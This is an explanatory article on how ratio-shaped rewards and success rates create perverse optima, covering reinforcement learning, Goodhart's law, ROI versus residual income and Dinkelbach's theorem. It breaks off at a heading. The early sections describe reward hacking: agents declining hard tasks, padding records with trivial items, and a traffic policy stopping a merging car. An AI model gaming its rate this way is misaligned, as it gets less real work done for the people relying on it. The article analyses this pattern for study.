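# Perverse optima of ratio-shaped rewards and success rates in reinforcement learning

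## How a rate can rise while results get worse

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward. Designers often make the reward a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct, the share of tests that a program passes, or the points scored per second. A *ratio objective* is a rate that someone wants to maximise, where the system's behaviour affects both the numerator and the denominator.

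An agent can raise a success rate or other ratio by attempting less, or by padding its record with easy work, while getting less done. A *perverse optimum* is the behaviour that scores highest on the stated objective but serves the designer's purpose less well than some other behaviour would. Accountants have described the same problem since the 1960s in managers who turn down profitable projects because they are judged by return on investment, which is a division's income divided by the capital invested in it.

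### Basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions; in current systems it is usually a trained model. An *episode* is one self-contained stretch of activity. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to language models. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the whole response is one episode, and a judge typically scores it only at the end. A reward given at the end is easy to write as a rate, because by then all the claims, tests or seconds can be counted.

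*Abstention* means declining to answer a question or attempt a task. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats it as a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to a cautious answer with a disclaimer. *Coverage* is the share of all questions or tasks that the system attempts. A model that is given 100 questions, answers 40 and gets 36 right has a coverage of 40% and an accuracy of 90% on the questions it attempted, but it answered only 36% of the full set correctly. Many systems decide whether to answer by comparing an uncertainty score with a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains that a stricter threshold can lower the error rate, but the system then answers fewer questions.

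*Precision* is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. *Recall* is the share of all possible correct outputs that the system produced. If a factory holds 50 faulty parts and an inspection program flags 20 parts, 18 of them faulty, the program's precision is 18/20, or 90%, and its recall is 18/50, or 36%. The program can change the denominator of its precision by flagging more or fewer parts, but it can't change the denominator of its recall, which is the number of faulty parts in the factory.

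### The averaging rule

Anyone who has kept track of a grade average knows the rule that governs all of this: a new mark raises the average only if it is higher than the average. Suppose a system has *a* good results from *b* items, and a further item or batch would add *c* good results and *d* items, with *b* and *d* both positive. Then

(*a* + *c*)/(*b* + *d*) > *a*/*b* exactly when *ab* + *bc* > *ab* + *ad*,

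which holds exactly when *bc* > *ad*, that is, when *c*/*d* > *a*/*b*.

An addition raises the ratio only if its own ratio exceeds the current one, regardless of how much good it does in absolute terms.

Suppose an agent has completed 9 tasks out of 10 and can attempt an eleventh, with a 60% chance of success. The attempt would add 0.6 expected successes but lower the expected success rate from 90% to about 87% (9.6 out of 11). An agent that maximises its success rate would therefore skip the task. Skipping it may be right if a failed attempt would do serious damage, but the agent would also skip it if failure were harmless, because the success rate doesn't account for the damage a failure does. An attempt raises the expected rate only if its chance of success is higher than the agent's current rate. A weaker agent with 5 successes in 10 would therefore raise its expected rate from 50% to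 about 51% by attempting the same task with the same 60% chance of success.

### Ways to raise a rate without better work

The rule leaves an agent with 9 successes in 10 several ways to protect or improve its 90% without doing anything better:

- It can decline items whose chance of success is below its average, as with the eleventh task.
- It can remove poor items that already count against it. If the one failure drops out of the record, 9 out of 10 becomes 9 out of 9.
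- It can add trivial items. Ten tasks that nobody needed and that cannot fail turn 9 out of 10 into 19 out of 20, or 95%. Splitting one easy item into several has a similar effect.

An agent that declines every item except the safest one gets a rate near 100% while doing almost no work. If it declines that item too, the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The designer has to assign a value for this case, and that choice determines whether doing nothing counts as the worst possible result or the best.

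Some rates have a penalty in the numerator, such as errors per statement or complaints per order, and the designer wants them low. Enlarging the denominator then improves the rate by diluting the penalty. A text with 4 errors in 100 statements has an error rate of 4%. Adding another 100 statements with 2 errors among them lowers the rate to 3%, although the reader now faces 6 errors instead of 4. Removing items also lowers the rate if their average penalty is higher than that of the rest. Erik Bernhardsson points out in *Ratio metrics*, a short essay on product tests at Spotify, that a radio feature's skip rate may improve because casual listeners have stopped using it, and may get worse because a better product has attracted them.

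The same effect arose unintentionally in a test on the MSN.com homepage. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a catalogue of misread experiments at Microsoft, describes a one-line change that made links open in a new browser tab. The homepage's average loading time rose by 8.32%, although the page had not become slower. Users no longer pressed the back button to return to it, so homepage loads fell by 7.8%, and the lost loads were mostly fast ones that the browser had stored.

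### Description and target, fixed and controllable denominators

In the MSN case, the rate misled its readers, although no one had changed the denominator to influence the rate. Even a rate used only to describe results can mislead whenever its denominator changes. Dmitriev and colleagues report another MSN experiment that moved a block of links higher up the page. Clicks on the block rose by 74% and displays by 200%, so its click rate fell by 40%. Revenue still went up, and the team judged the change a success. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend publishing the numerator and denominator next to the ratio.

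Precision can also mislead when it is reported without the number of actions behind it. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited a simulator of network defence in which a defender can restore a computer from a clean image, with a penalty of one point per restore. A hand-written rule that supervised a learned defender, KEEP, chose its restores with 65.2% precision, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone, and recovered more. But when the rule sent commands without waiting for busy agents, it scored 332.97 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because of the restore penalties. When it waited until the agents were free, the data did not show which scored better.

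Once a rate becomes a target, its denominator no longer changes by accident. This is usually called Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) tested the law in small simulated environments by optimising a stand-in reward increasingly hard while tracking the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak. The rewards were ordinary sums rather than ratios, so this figure doesn't estimate how often rates fail, though it does indicate that the pattern is common without being universal.

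In traffic control, average speed can rise while commutes get longer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. Under a policy modelled on normal human driving, higher average speed was associated with shorter commutes. But when average speed was the target, larger models in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) learned to stop the car that was waiting to merge. This kept the main road fast and raised average speed, but made commute times worse. This can happen because a stationary car lowers the average only by its own share, while its delay can grow without limit.

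The other condition is that the agent can change the denominator. In a set exam, the examiner fixes the number of questions and counts a blank as wrong, so a candidate gains nothing by skipping. If the agent with 9 successes had been given eleven set tasks, leaving the last one undone would give it 9 out of 11, or 82%, while attempting it would raise the expected result to 87%. The same task at the same odds now raises the rate. For product tests, Bernhardsson advises against most ratios but accepts dividing by the number of registered users in each test group, because that number stays fixed. Sutton and Barto state the general principle that a goal must lie outside the agent's direct control, and an agent that can change the denominator directly controls part of its goal.

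Declining, removing and padding therefore increase reward only when the rate is a target and the agent controls the denominator. A fixed denominator prevents all three, but the agent can still raise its score in other ways without improving its results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines checklist rewards, in which each criterion met adds a fixed share of the total weight. A correct decision on how urgently a patient needs care can earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. When the researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a concrete item without analysing it earned a lot of points.

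### Ratio of totals and average of ratios

Two ways of computing an overall rate from batches of results can rank policies differently. One divides total successes by total attempts. The other computes a rate for each batch and averages the rates. Suppose each batch offers ten tasks, and policy A attempts only one task in the first batch.

| | First batch | Second batch | Ratio of totals | Average of ratios |
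|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 of 1 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 11 = 45% | (100% + 40%)/2 = 70% |
| Policy B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 = 60% | (60% + 60%)/2 = 60% |

Policy B completes more than twice as many tasks as Policy A and has the higher ratio of totals. Policy A still has the higher average of ratios, because that average gives its single safe success as much weight as ten attempts elsewhere.

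A new task raises a ratio of totals if its chance of success exceeds the overall rate, but it raises an average of ratios if its chance exceeds the rate of its own batch. With 4 successes out of 10 in one batch and 8 out of 10 in another, both methods give 60%. Adding a task with a 50% chance of success to the weaker batch slightly raises the expected average of ratios and lowers the expected ratio of totals. An agent judged on totals therefore has reason to move its attempts from hard batches to easy ones, while an agent judged on the average has reason to drop the tasks least likely to succeed within each batch.

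Dmitriev and colleagues prefer the average of ratios, taken over users, partly because very active users cannot dominate it and partly because the experimenter controls its denominator, the number of users. The denominator of each user's own rate can still change, as it did with the block of links.

Language-model training often uses an average of ratios by default, because each response receives its own score and training maximises the expected score. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, rewards each response with a weighted harmonic mean of its precision and recall. This mean stays low if either component is low, so high recall cannot make up for very poor precision, or the reverse. If precision were the whole reward, adding a claim would raise the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being correct exceeded the precision of the rest of the response, regardless of the model's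 precision on other responses.

### Reward hacking

Gaming a rate is a form of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward the designer wrote down but harms the designer's real objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming and specification gaming among the closely related terms. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Its examples include universities that reject their strongest applicants to look more selective. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals of two reward functions under policy π. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises the first total and lowers the second. Success count and success rate meet this condition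 for the agent with the eleventh task, because attempting it raises expected successes from 9 to 9.6 but lowers the rate from 90% to 87%. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, across all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy alike. The proof requires expected reward to be linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. The theorem therefore does not cover expected successes divided by expected attempts, which is not linear in this way, but the averaging rule supplies the required pair of policies directly. Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too strict, since hardly any realistic proxy could meet it. They define hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and ending with a lower true reward than that base policy achieved. On their definition, with completed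 tasks as the true reward, an agent that learns to decline hard tasks has hacked its success rate only if it completes fewer tasks than the base policy did.

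## Division managers judged by return on investment

Large companies often split into divisions and let each division's manager decide what to make, buy and sell. Accountants call such a division an investment centre, because its manager controls assets as well as revenue and costs. Profit alone is a poor way to judge the manager, since a division with more assets ought to earn more. Saylor Academy's *How Do Managers Evaluate Performance in Decentralized Organizations?*, an open textbook chapter, compares two divisions that each earn $10,000, one with $200,000 of assets and the other with $400,000. The first has a return on investment (ROI) of 5% and the second 2.5%.

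*Donaldson Brown (1885–1965)*, a study of a General Motors finance executive who promoted return on investment (ROI), describes it as a dominant approach to financial management in industrial companies by the 1950s. When a manager's bonus depends on ROI, the manager is rewarded for a ratio and can change its denominator, capital, by buying or selling assets.

The usual alternative is residual income, or RI. Biddle, Bowen and Wallace (1999), in *Evidence on EVA®*, credit General Electric with coining the name in the 1950s and trace the idea itself to the 1770s. The formula is

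RI = income − (cost of capital × capital).

The cost of capital is the average return that lenders and shareholders require on their money, weighted by how much each group supplies. Residual income is the accounting example of a *fixed-charge objective*, the numerator minus a set charge for each unit of the denominator. Biddle and colleagues also write it as (ROI − cost of capital) × capital, so a large investment with a thin margin can be worth more than a small one with a wide margin. ACCA's *performance measurement*, a teaching article from an accountancy body, illustrates this with a bank that lends any amount at 10%. Borrowing 100 and investing it at 25% leaves 15 a year after interest, while borrowing 1 million and investing it at 15% leaves 50,000.

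### Three projects and three measures

The standard argument against ROI as a target goes back to *Divisional Performance* (Solomons, 1965). *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* (Balachandran, 2006) found it repeated in management accounting textbooks over the following decades and summarised it as a choice among three projects. The figures below are made up to illustrate that argument and assume a cost of capital of 10%.

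| Projects taken | Capital | Yearly income | ROI | Capital charge | Residual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| B | 200 | 36 | 18% | 20 | 16 |
| C | 300 | 24 | 8% | 30 | −6 |
| A and B | 300 | 66 | 22% | 30 | 36 |
| A, B and C | 600 | 90 | 15% | 60 | 30 |

A manager who maximises ROI takes only A, because adding B would pull the rate down from 30% to 22%. But B earns 16 a year more than the cost of its capital, and the company loses that 16 if the manager turns B down. A manager who maximises residual income takes both.

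A manager who maximises earnings takes all three. Earnings are calculated after deducting interest on loans, but not the return that shareholders require. If the company can borrow at 5%, financing C entirely with loans costs 15 in interest and still adds 9 to earnings. But C returns less than the 10% that lenders and shareholders require on average, so it makes the owners worse off. The textbook argument therefore predicts that a company moving from ROI to residual income will invest more, and one moving from earnings to residual income will invest less.

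The example assumes a new division that owns nothing else. Balachandran notes that the choice is less clear when the manager already has assets, because it depends on the size and return of those assets. Under the averaging rule, the manager then compares a new project's return with the division's current ROI. Another teaching article, from ACCA, describes a division with an ROI of 15.9% and a cost of capital of 10%. Its manager would probably reject a project returning 12%, although the project would add value.

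The same rule that makes strong divisions invest too little makes weak ones invest too much. Suppose a division earns 50 on capital of 1,000, an ROI of 5%. Taking C would raise its ROI to 5.7% (74 out of 1,300) but lower its residual income from −50 to −56. A manager judged by ROI acts as if the cost of capital were the division's current ROI. Dinkelbach's theorem makes this equivalence exact when the cost is set to the best achievable ratio. Under residual income, all divisions face the same 10% hurdle.

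### Selling a sound asset

If the division already owns A and B, its ROI is 22%. If the manager sells B for 200, its value in the accounts, and returns the cash to head office, the division keeps 30 of income on 100 of capital. Its ROI rises to 30%, but its residual income falls from 36 to 20. The cash has to leave the division for this to work, since idle cash would normally still count as part of the division's capital.

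Whether the company loses by the sale depends on the price. If B would have kept earning 36 a year indefinitely, that income is worth 360 at a 10% cost of capital, so the company loses 160 by selling at 200 but gains 40 by selling at 400. The manager's ROI after the sale is 30% in either case, unless the company counts a gain on the sale as income that year.

In a similar case from ACCA's first article, a division can sell assets worth $2.3 million that earn $0.3 million a year. This 13% return is above the cost of capital, so the sale would lower the division's residual income, even though it would raise its ROI.

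### Assets that improve with age

Capital in the accounts is usually the book value of the assets, which is their purchase price minus the depreciation charged so far. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its years of use, and the straight-line method charges the same amount each year. As the book value shrinks, the same income produces a higher ROI.

Suppose a machine costs 1,000, lasts five years and brings in 270 in cash each year. Straight-line depreciation is 200 a year, which leaves a yearly income of 70.

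| Year | Book value at start | Income | ROI | Residual income at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | −30 |
| 2 | 800 | 70 | 8.75% | −10 |
| 3 | 600 | 70 | 11.7% | 10 |
| 4 | 400 | 70 | 17.5% | 30 |
| 5 | 200 | 70 | 35% | 50 |

The machine's ROI is five times as high in the last year as in the first, although the machine itself has not improved. Replacing it with an identical new one would cut ROI from 35% back to 7%. Residual income has the same defect because the capital charge shrinks with the book value. Replacement would reduce residual income from 50 to −30. Both ACCA articles warn that either measure can encourage managers to keep outdated equipment.

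A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has a reason not to buy the machine, since the first two years look bad on both measures. The purchase is still worthwhile, because its *net present value* (the future cash discounted at the cost of capital, minus the purchase price) is about 23.5.

Accounting conventions also distort comparisons between businesses. ACCA's second article gives the example of two hotel companies, only one of which has revalued its properties. The revaluation enlarges that company's asset base, so its ROI and residual income look worse.

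*The Case against ROI Control* (Dearden, 1969), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, attacked ROI partly on similar grounds. Dearden considered ROI too simple a model of a complex process, especially where divisions have different profit objectives and different types of fixed assets. He also argued that it is hard to measure profit over a short period and to decide who is responsible when a division misses its target. He wanted divisions to keep making their own decisions, but with more realistic profit objectives and time spans. Several of these complaints also apply to residual income, because it uses the same income and capital figures.

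### Depreciation rules that fit the decision

Bromwich and Walker (1998), in *Residual income past and future*, describe this mismatch as perhaps the major problem to come out of the debate of the 1960s and 1970s: how to make one year's residual income agree with a project's net present value. Over a project's whole life the two already agree. Discounting the machine's five residual incomes at 10% gives

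−30/1.1 − 10/1.1² + 10/1.1³ + 30/1.1⁴ + 50/1.1⁵ ≈ 23.5,

which is its net present value. Any other depreciation schedule that writes off the full 1,000 gives the same total. Charging more depreciation early lowers income in that year, but it also lowers the book value and hence the capital charge in later years, and the two effects cancel after discounting. The schedule changes only the timing.

Reichelstein (1997), in *Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation*, asked which measures make a manager accept every project with a positive net present value and no others, a property called goal congruence. He showed that residual income is the only linear combination of current cash flow, depreciation, book value and new investment that has this property. ROI is a quotient, so this result doesn't cover it, but project B already shows that ROI is not goal congruent. Many depreciation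 rules work with residual income if the manager discounts the future at the same rate as the owner, but only one works if the manager's discount rate could take a range of values.

Rogerson (1997) reached a matching result from the other direction in *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives*. He looked for a rule for allocating an investment's cost over the years that would always lead the manager to invest the efficient amount. Only one rule does, and the income measure it produces is residual income.

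The reason is easiest to see for a single project. Suppose everyone knows the pattern of its yearly benefits, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, but only the manager knows their scale *b*, so that the cash in year *t* is *bx*ₜ. The company sets the total yearly charge, depreciation plus the cost of capital, at *kx*ₜ. It chooses *k* so that the discounted charges add up to the purchase price. Residual income in year *t* is then

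*bx*ₜ − *kx*ₜ = (*b* − *k*)*x*ₜ.

If the benefits are positive in every year, residual income has the same sign in every year. It is positive exactly when *b* is greater than *k*, which is also when the net present value is positive. A manager who plans to leave after two years and one who plans to stay for five therefore reach the same decision.

The machine's cash flow is constant, so the rule gives a charge of about 263.8 a year. Residual income is then about 6.2 every year, instead of running from −30 to 50. Accountants call this schedule annuity depreciation. *Dynamic Performance Measurement* (Dutta, 2007), a survey of this research, notes that Solomons had already seen that the schedule suits projects with constant cash flows.

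In an earlier working paper, Rogerson (1993) explained that the rule works for any pay scheme in which higher measured income never reduces pay, however the manager weighs money now against money later. The company therefore doesn't need to know the manager's preferences, and it can design the pay scheme to solve some other problem. But it does need to know how the benefits will be spread over time, which may be hard to foresee for a new product.

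Ordinary accounts often follow other rules. Rogerson showed that charging the whole cost of intangible assets in the first year leads managers to invest too little in them. For tangible assets, he thought current practice could cause too much or too little investment. The consulting firm Stern Stewart addressed the first problem in Economic Value Added (EVA), a trademarked version of residual income launched in the late 1980s. EVA treats research spending as an asset and writes it off over several years. According to Saylor Academy, this gives managers a new incentive to overstate how long the research will be useful, because a longer life means a smaller yearly charge.

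### What companies did after changing the measure

Many American companies began to include residual income in executive pay in the 1990s, which allowed researchers to test the textbook predictions. In 1997 James Wallace compared forty adopters with forty similar companies that had kept traditional pay schemes. Biddle and colleagues report that the adopters' asset disposals rose by 100% relative to the comparison companies, and their new investment fell by 21%. Their sales per dollar of assets rose by 14%.

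These figures are hard to interpret. The adopters had been investing more than the comparison companies before the change, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Biddle and colleagues, including Wallace, add that managers may have cut good projects as well as bad ones. Companies also choose whether to adopt such schemes, and may reorganise in other ways at the same time.

Kleiman (1999), in *Some New Evidence On Eva Companies*, found that capital spending at EVA adopters rose after adoption, though more slowly than at companies in the S&P 500. He contrasted this with Wallace's result. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since Wallace measured a fall relative to similar companies, and spending at Kleiman's adopters also fell behind that of the S&P 500 companies.

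Wallace and Kleiman had both assumed that companies switched to residual income from earnings, which should reduce investment. Balachandran proposed a different explanation, that companies switching from ROI should invest more and that combining the two groups in one sample would hide both effects. Balachandran searched company filings and identified 181 firms that had adopted pay based on residual income between 1986 and 1998, of which 147 had usable financial data. Before the change, 56 of the 147 had used ROI and 67 had used earnings. The filings of the other 24 did not include the earlier measure.

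He measured investment as spending on new assets minus disposals, as a share of the firm's total assets at the start of the year. For each group, he compared the change in investment in the first year of residual income pay with a yearly change under the old scheme.

| Earlier measure | Yearly change under the old scheme | Change in first year of residual income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +2.0 points | −1.2 points | −3.2 points |
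| ROI | −0.2 points | +2.8 points | +3.0 points |

The two groups moved in opposite directions, as the textbook argument predicts, and the 6.2-percentage-point gap between them was statistically significant at the 5% level. When Balachandran pooled all the firms, the movements cancelled out and he found no effect on investment.

The results within each group were much weaker. Without control variables, the fall in the earnings group was significant only at the 10% level, and the rise in the ROI group was not significant. With Wallace's controls, only the rise in the ROI group was significant at that level. With a fuller set of controls, neither change was significant, but the gap between the groups was still a significant 5.3 points. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the groups than for the claim that companies leaving ROI invest more. Balachandran found a gap of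 only 1.8 points when using medians and comparing each firm with a similar non-adopter, which suggests that a minority of firms with large changes accounted for much of the average gap.

Company accounts can't show how many good projects an ROI manager turned down, because a firm that invested little may have had nothing worth investing in. Balachandran tried to address this by restricting the ROI group to firms that already earned more than their cost of capital, where the averaging rule would block worthwhile projects. The gap was 6.0 points, significant at the 10% level. He also checked research spending, which lowers earnings, ROI and residual income alike, and found no change, so a general shift in the firms' spending is less likely to explain the result.

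He warned against reading the study as a case for or against residual income. Companies may adopt a measure because they already plan to invest more or less, so the pay scheme might result from the investment plans instead of causing them.

His explanation for the disagreement between Wallace and Kleiman is plausible but tentative. Among the firms whose earlier measure he could identify, 40% of Wallace's and 51% of Kleiman's had used ROI. A larger share of ROI firms would make a fall in investment harder to find. But he could not identify the earlier measure for 10 of Wallace's 40 firms or 28 of Kleiman's 69, and those firms could change the comparison.

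*The Long-Term Effect of Economic Value Added Adoption*, a later study of 89 EVA adopters with data from 1981 to 2012, also supports only part of Wallace's account. The adopters' new investment fell relative to that of similar companies, as Wallace had found, but their asset disposals did not change, and they used their assets less intensively.

### Risk under ROI and residual income

The way a measure presents results can also influence managers. In *The Effect of Performance Measures on Risk in Capital Investment Decisions*, Brown, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked 100 online participants to act as division managers and choose between pairs of projects. Every project required $700 and had the same expected income, but some were riskier than others. Some participants saw each possible outcome as an ROI and others saw it as residual income, but both groups were paid the same for a given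 outcome.

Participants chose the riskier project 53% of the time under ROI and 45% under residual income. The difference was marginally significant (p = 0.07). It came mostly from relatively risk-averse participants, who chose the riskier project 48% of the time under ROI and 37% under residual income. The others chose it 55% of the time under ROI and 52% under residual income.

Brown and colleagues favour the explanation that people try first to avoid a negative result. With a required return of 10%, a profit of $50 on $700 is an ROI of about 7% but a residual income of −$20. The ROI figure looks like a modest success, so cautious people feel freer to pursue a larger gain. Companies often find their managers too cautious, so Brown and colleagues suggest that this effect might make ROI's tendency to discourage investment less serious than accountants have thought. The experiment can't settle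 that point because it fixed the capital at $700. Participants couldn't raise ROI by investing less, which is the behaviour at issue in the textbook argument.

### Comparing divisions and setting the charge

ROI remains useful for comparing divisions of different sizes. Residual income is an amount of money, so a large division can have more of it just because it has more capital. With a 10% capital charge, a division with capital of 10,000 and an ROI of 11% has a residual income of 100, while one with capital of 500 and an ROI of 25% has only 75. Saylor Academy recommends judging each manager by how much residual income grows between periods, and Balachandran notes that bonuses typically depend on such improvement. According to Saylor Academy, most organisations that use residual income also keep ROI, so that they can compare divisions by ROI and guide investment by residual income.

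Residual income also needs a capital charge, which head office has to set. In the three-project example, any charge between 8% and 18% leads the manager to take A and B and refuse C, so a moderate error does no harm. At 20% the manager turns down B, as the ROI maximiser does, and at 5% the manager accepts C. According to ACCA's second article, companies often set the charge too low by including only the cost of debt, which understates the full cost of capital.

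Stanford GSB (2002), summarising work by Dutta and Stefan Reichelstein, reports that the capital charge should vary with a project's risk. Owners may also have reason to set it above the cost of capital. Managers usually know more than the owners about a project's prospects, and Dutta explains that this knowledge allows them to obtain higher pay. The owners do best to count that extra pay as a cost of investing and raise the charge accordingly, even though managers will then turn down some projects that earn more than the cost of capital.

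## What maximising a ratio charges for each unit of the denominator

A manager who maximises return on investment (ROI) acts as if each unit of capital cost the highest achievable ROI, even if head office doesn't charge for capital. Dinkelbach's theorem extends this to any ratio with a positive denominator: maximising the ratio is equivalent to maximising the numerator after subtracting the highest achievable ratio for each unit of the denominator.

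### Dinkelbach's theorem

Let *x* be a possible choice, such as a set of projects or a policy, with numerator *N*(*x*) and denominator *D*(*x*). Suppose that *D*(*x*) is positive for every choice and that at least one choice reaches the highest ratio, *k*\*. Then a choice maximises *N*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) exactly when it maximises

*N*(*x*) − *k*\**D*(*x*).

Since *k*\* is the highest ratio, *N*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) ≤ *k*\* for every *x*. Multiplying both sides by *D*(*x*), which is positive, and rearranging gives *N*(*x*) − *k*\**D*(*x*) ≤ 0, with equality exactly when the ratio of *x* is *k*\*. The maximum difference is therefore zero, and the choices that reach it are the ones with the best ratio.

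In *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, Dinkelbach (1967) credited the theorem to Jagannathan, who had published it a year earlier, and gave a simpler proof. Operations researchers wanted the result because a difference is usually easier to maximise than a quotient. The survey *Fractional Programming* (Frenk and Schaible, 2004) lists return on investment, cost per unit of time and return per unit of risk among the field's applications.

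The difference in the theorem subtracts a fixed charge for each unit of the denominator, as residual income does for each unit of capital. A ratio maximiser therefore makes the same choice as a residual-income maximiser whose capital charge equals *k*\*. If the true charge per unit is *c*, maximising the ratio and maximising residual income with charge *c* may lead to different choices whenever *k*\* differs from *c*.

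The direction of the disagreement is predictable, because raising the charge never increases the denominator of the best choice. Suppose *x* is best at charge *k* and *y* is best at a higher charge *k*′. Then

*N*(*x*) − *kD*(*x*) ≥ *N*(*y*) − *kD*(*y*) and *N*(*y*) − *k*′*D*(*y*) ≥ *N*(*x*) − *k*′*D*(*x*).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the numerators leaves (*k*′ − *k*)(*D*(*x*) − *D*(*y*)) ≥ 0, so *D*(*y*) can't exceed *D*(*x*). A ratio maximiser therefore tends to use too little of the resource when its best ratio is above the real cost, and too much when that ratio is below it.

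### Finding the charge in rounds

We don't know *k*\* before solving the problem, but we can test whether a trial value *k* is too high or too low. The difference *N* − *kD* equals *D* × (*N*/*D* − *k*), so its maximum is positive if some choice has a ratio above *k*, zero if *k* is the best ratio, and negative if every ratio is below *k*. *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems* (Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno, 1992) describes two methods that use this test. One repeatedly halves the range in which *k*\* must lie. The other, Dinkelbach's algorithm, finds the choice that maximises *N* − *kD* at the current *k*, makes that choice's ratio the new *k*, and repeats until the maximum is zero.

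The accounting example has three projects, and the manager must take at least one. A earns 30 on capital of 100, B earns 36 on 200, and C earns 24 on 300. Each project's column gives its income minus the charge on its capital.

| Charge | A | B | C | Best choice | ROI of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 36 | 24 | A, B and C | 15% |
| 15% | 15 | 6 | −21 | A and B | 22% |
| 22% | 8 | −8 | −42 | A | 30% |
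| 30% | 0 | −24 | −66 | A | 30% |

At 30% the maximum is zero and the algorithm stops. B drops out once the charge passes 18%, although capital costs only 10%.

The last row also shows why the example requires at least one project. At a charge of 30%, A's income equals its charge, so A scores zero. An empty selection would also score zero, although its ROI is undefined.

The algorithm usually needs few rounds. Matsui and colleagues proved that, for selecting items from a list of *n* with whole-number values no larger than *M*, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to log(*nM*). Schaible showed in *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* that convergence is superlinear, meaning each round removes a growing share of the remaining error. *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (Kouarfate, Dion and colleagues, 2026) uses the algorithm to choose how to split data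 into groups for prediction, and *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) restates its main properties for agents rewarded per unit of time.

A system can arrive at the same charge without running this algorithm. Reinforcement learning often improves a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the objective fastest. For a ratio, calculus gives this direction as

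∇(*N*/*D*) = (∇*N* − (*N*/*D*)∇*D*)/*D*,

where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the policy's adjustable numbers. Each small step therefore follows a fixed-charge objective whose charge is the current ratio. This is the averaging rule again, applied to small changes in behaviour. As training raises the ratio, the charge rises with it.

### When only the best item survives

The manager in the example ends up with a single project, and this result isn't specific to the numbers used. Suppose any non-empty selection of items is allowed, and the numerator and denominator are both sums over the selected items. The ratio of a selection is then the average of its items' ratios, weighted by their denominators. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the best selection contains only items with the highest ratio. If one item has a higher ratio than all the others, the best selection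 is that item alone, however small it is.

This result changes when the manager can't remove part of the denominator. Suppose the division also has 100 of capital tied up in buildings that earn nothing and can't be sold. Taking A alone now gives an ROI of 30/200, or 15%. A and B together give 66/400, or 16.5%, and all three give 90/700, or about 13%. The manager keeps B because its return of 18% is above the implied charge of 16.5%.

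With more idle capital, the charge falls further. If the buildings account for 600, the manager gets the best ROI, 7.5%, by taking all three projects, including C, which returns less than the cost of capital. Maximising ROI leads to the same choice as maximising residual income only if the implied charge is between 8% and 18%, which the ROI formula does not ensure. In this example, the idle capital would have to be between about 67 and 525.

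If the manager can't change the denominator, *k*\**D* is the same for every choice, so maximising the ratio is the same as maximising the numerator.

### Denominators near zero

The theorem assumes that some choice reaches the highest ratio, which can fail to hold if the denominator can shrink towards zero. Suppose a division can invest any amount *K* and earns 6√*K* a year, so each extra unit of capital earns less than the one before. If capital is charged at 10% a year, residual income is highest at *K* = 900, where income is 180 and the charge is 90.

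| Capital | Yearly income | ROI | Residual income at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 180 | 20% | 90 |
| 9 | 18 | 200% | 17.1 |
| 0.09 | 1.8 | 2,000% | about 1.8 |

ROI has no maximum here, because every cut in capital raises it. As capital shrinks, the implied charge on each unit grows without limit while income falls towards zero. In practice, the outcome depends on the smallest investment the company permits.

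*Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) adds 1 to the denominator's running total to avoid dividing by zero. This makes no difference in the long run if the total keeps growing. If nothing else is added to the denominator while the numerator grows without limit, the long-run ratio is infinite. Infinity is the worst possible score in the paper, which minimises a cost ratio, but it would be the best if the same ratio were maximised.

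### Padding as a credit

When the numerator counts something bad, minimising the ratio rewards each unit of the denominator instead of penalising it. For example, minimising errors per statement is the same as minimising errors − *m* × statements, where *m* is the lowest error rate the writer can reach. Each added statement subtracts *m* from the quantity being minimised.

In the earlier example, adding 100 statements with 2 errors lowered a text's error rate from 4% to 3%. If the original 100 statements are required and 3% is the lowest achievable rate, *m* is 0.03. At 0.03 per statement, the 100 added statements offset 3 errors, while adding only 2.

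### Improvement at one task

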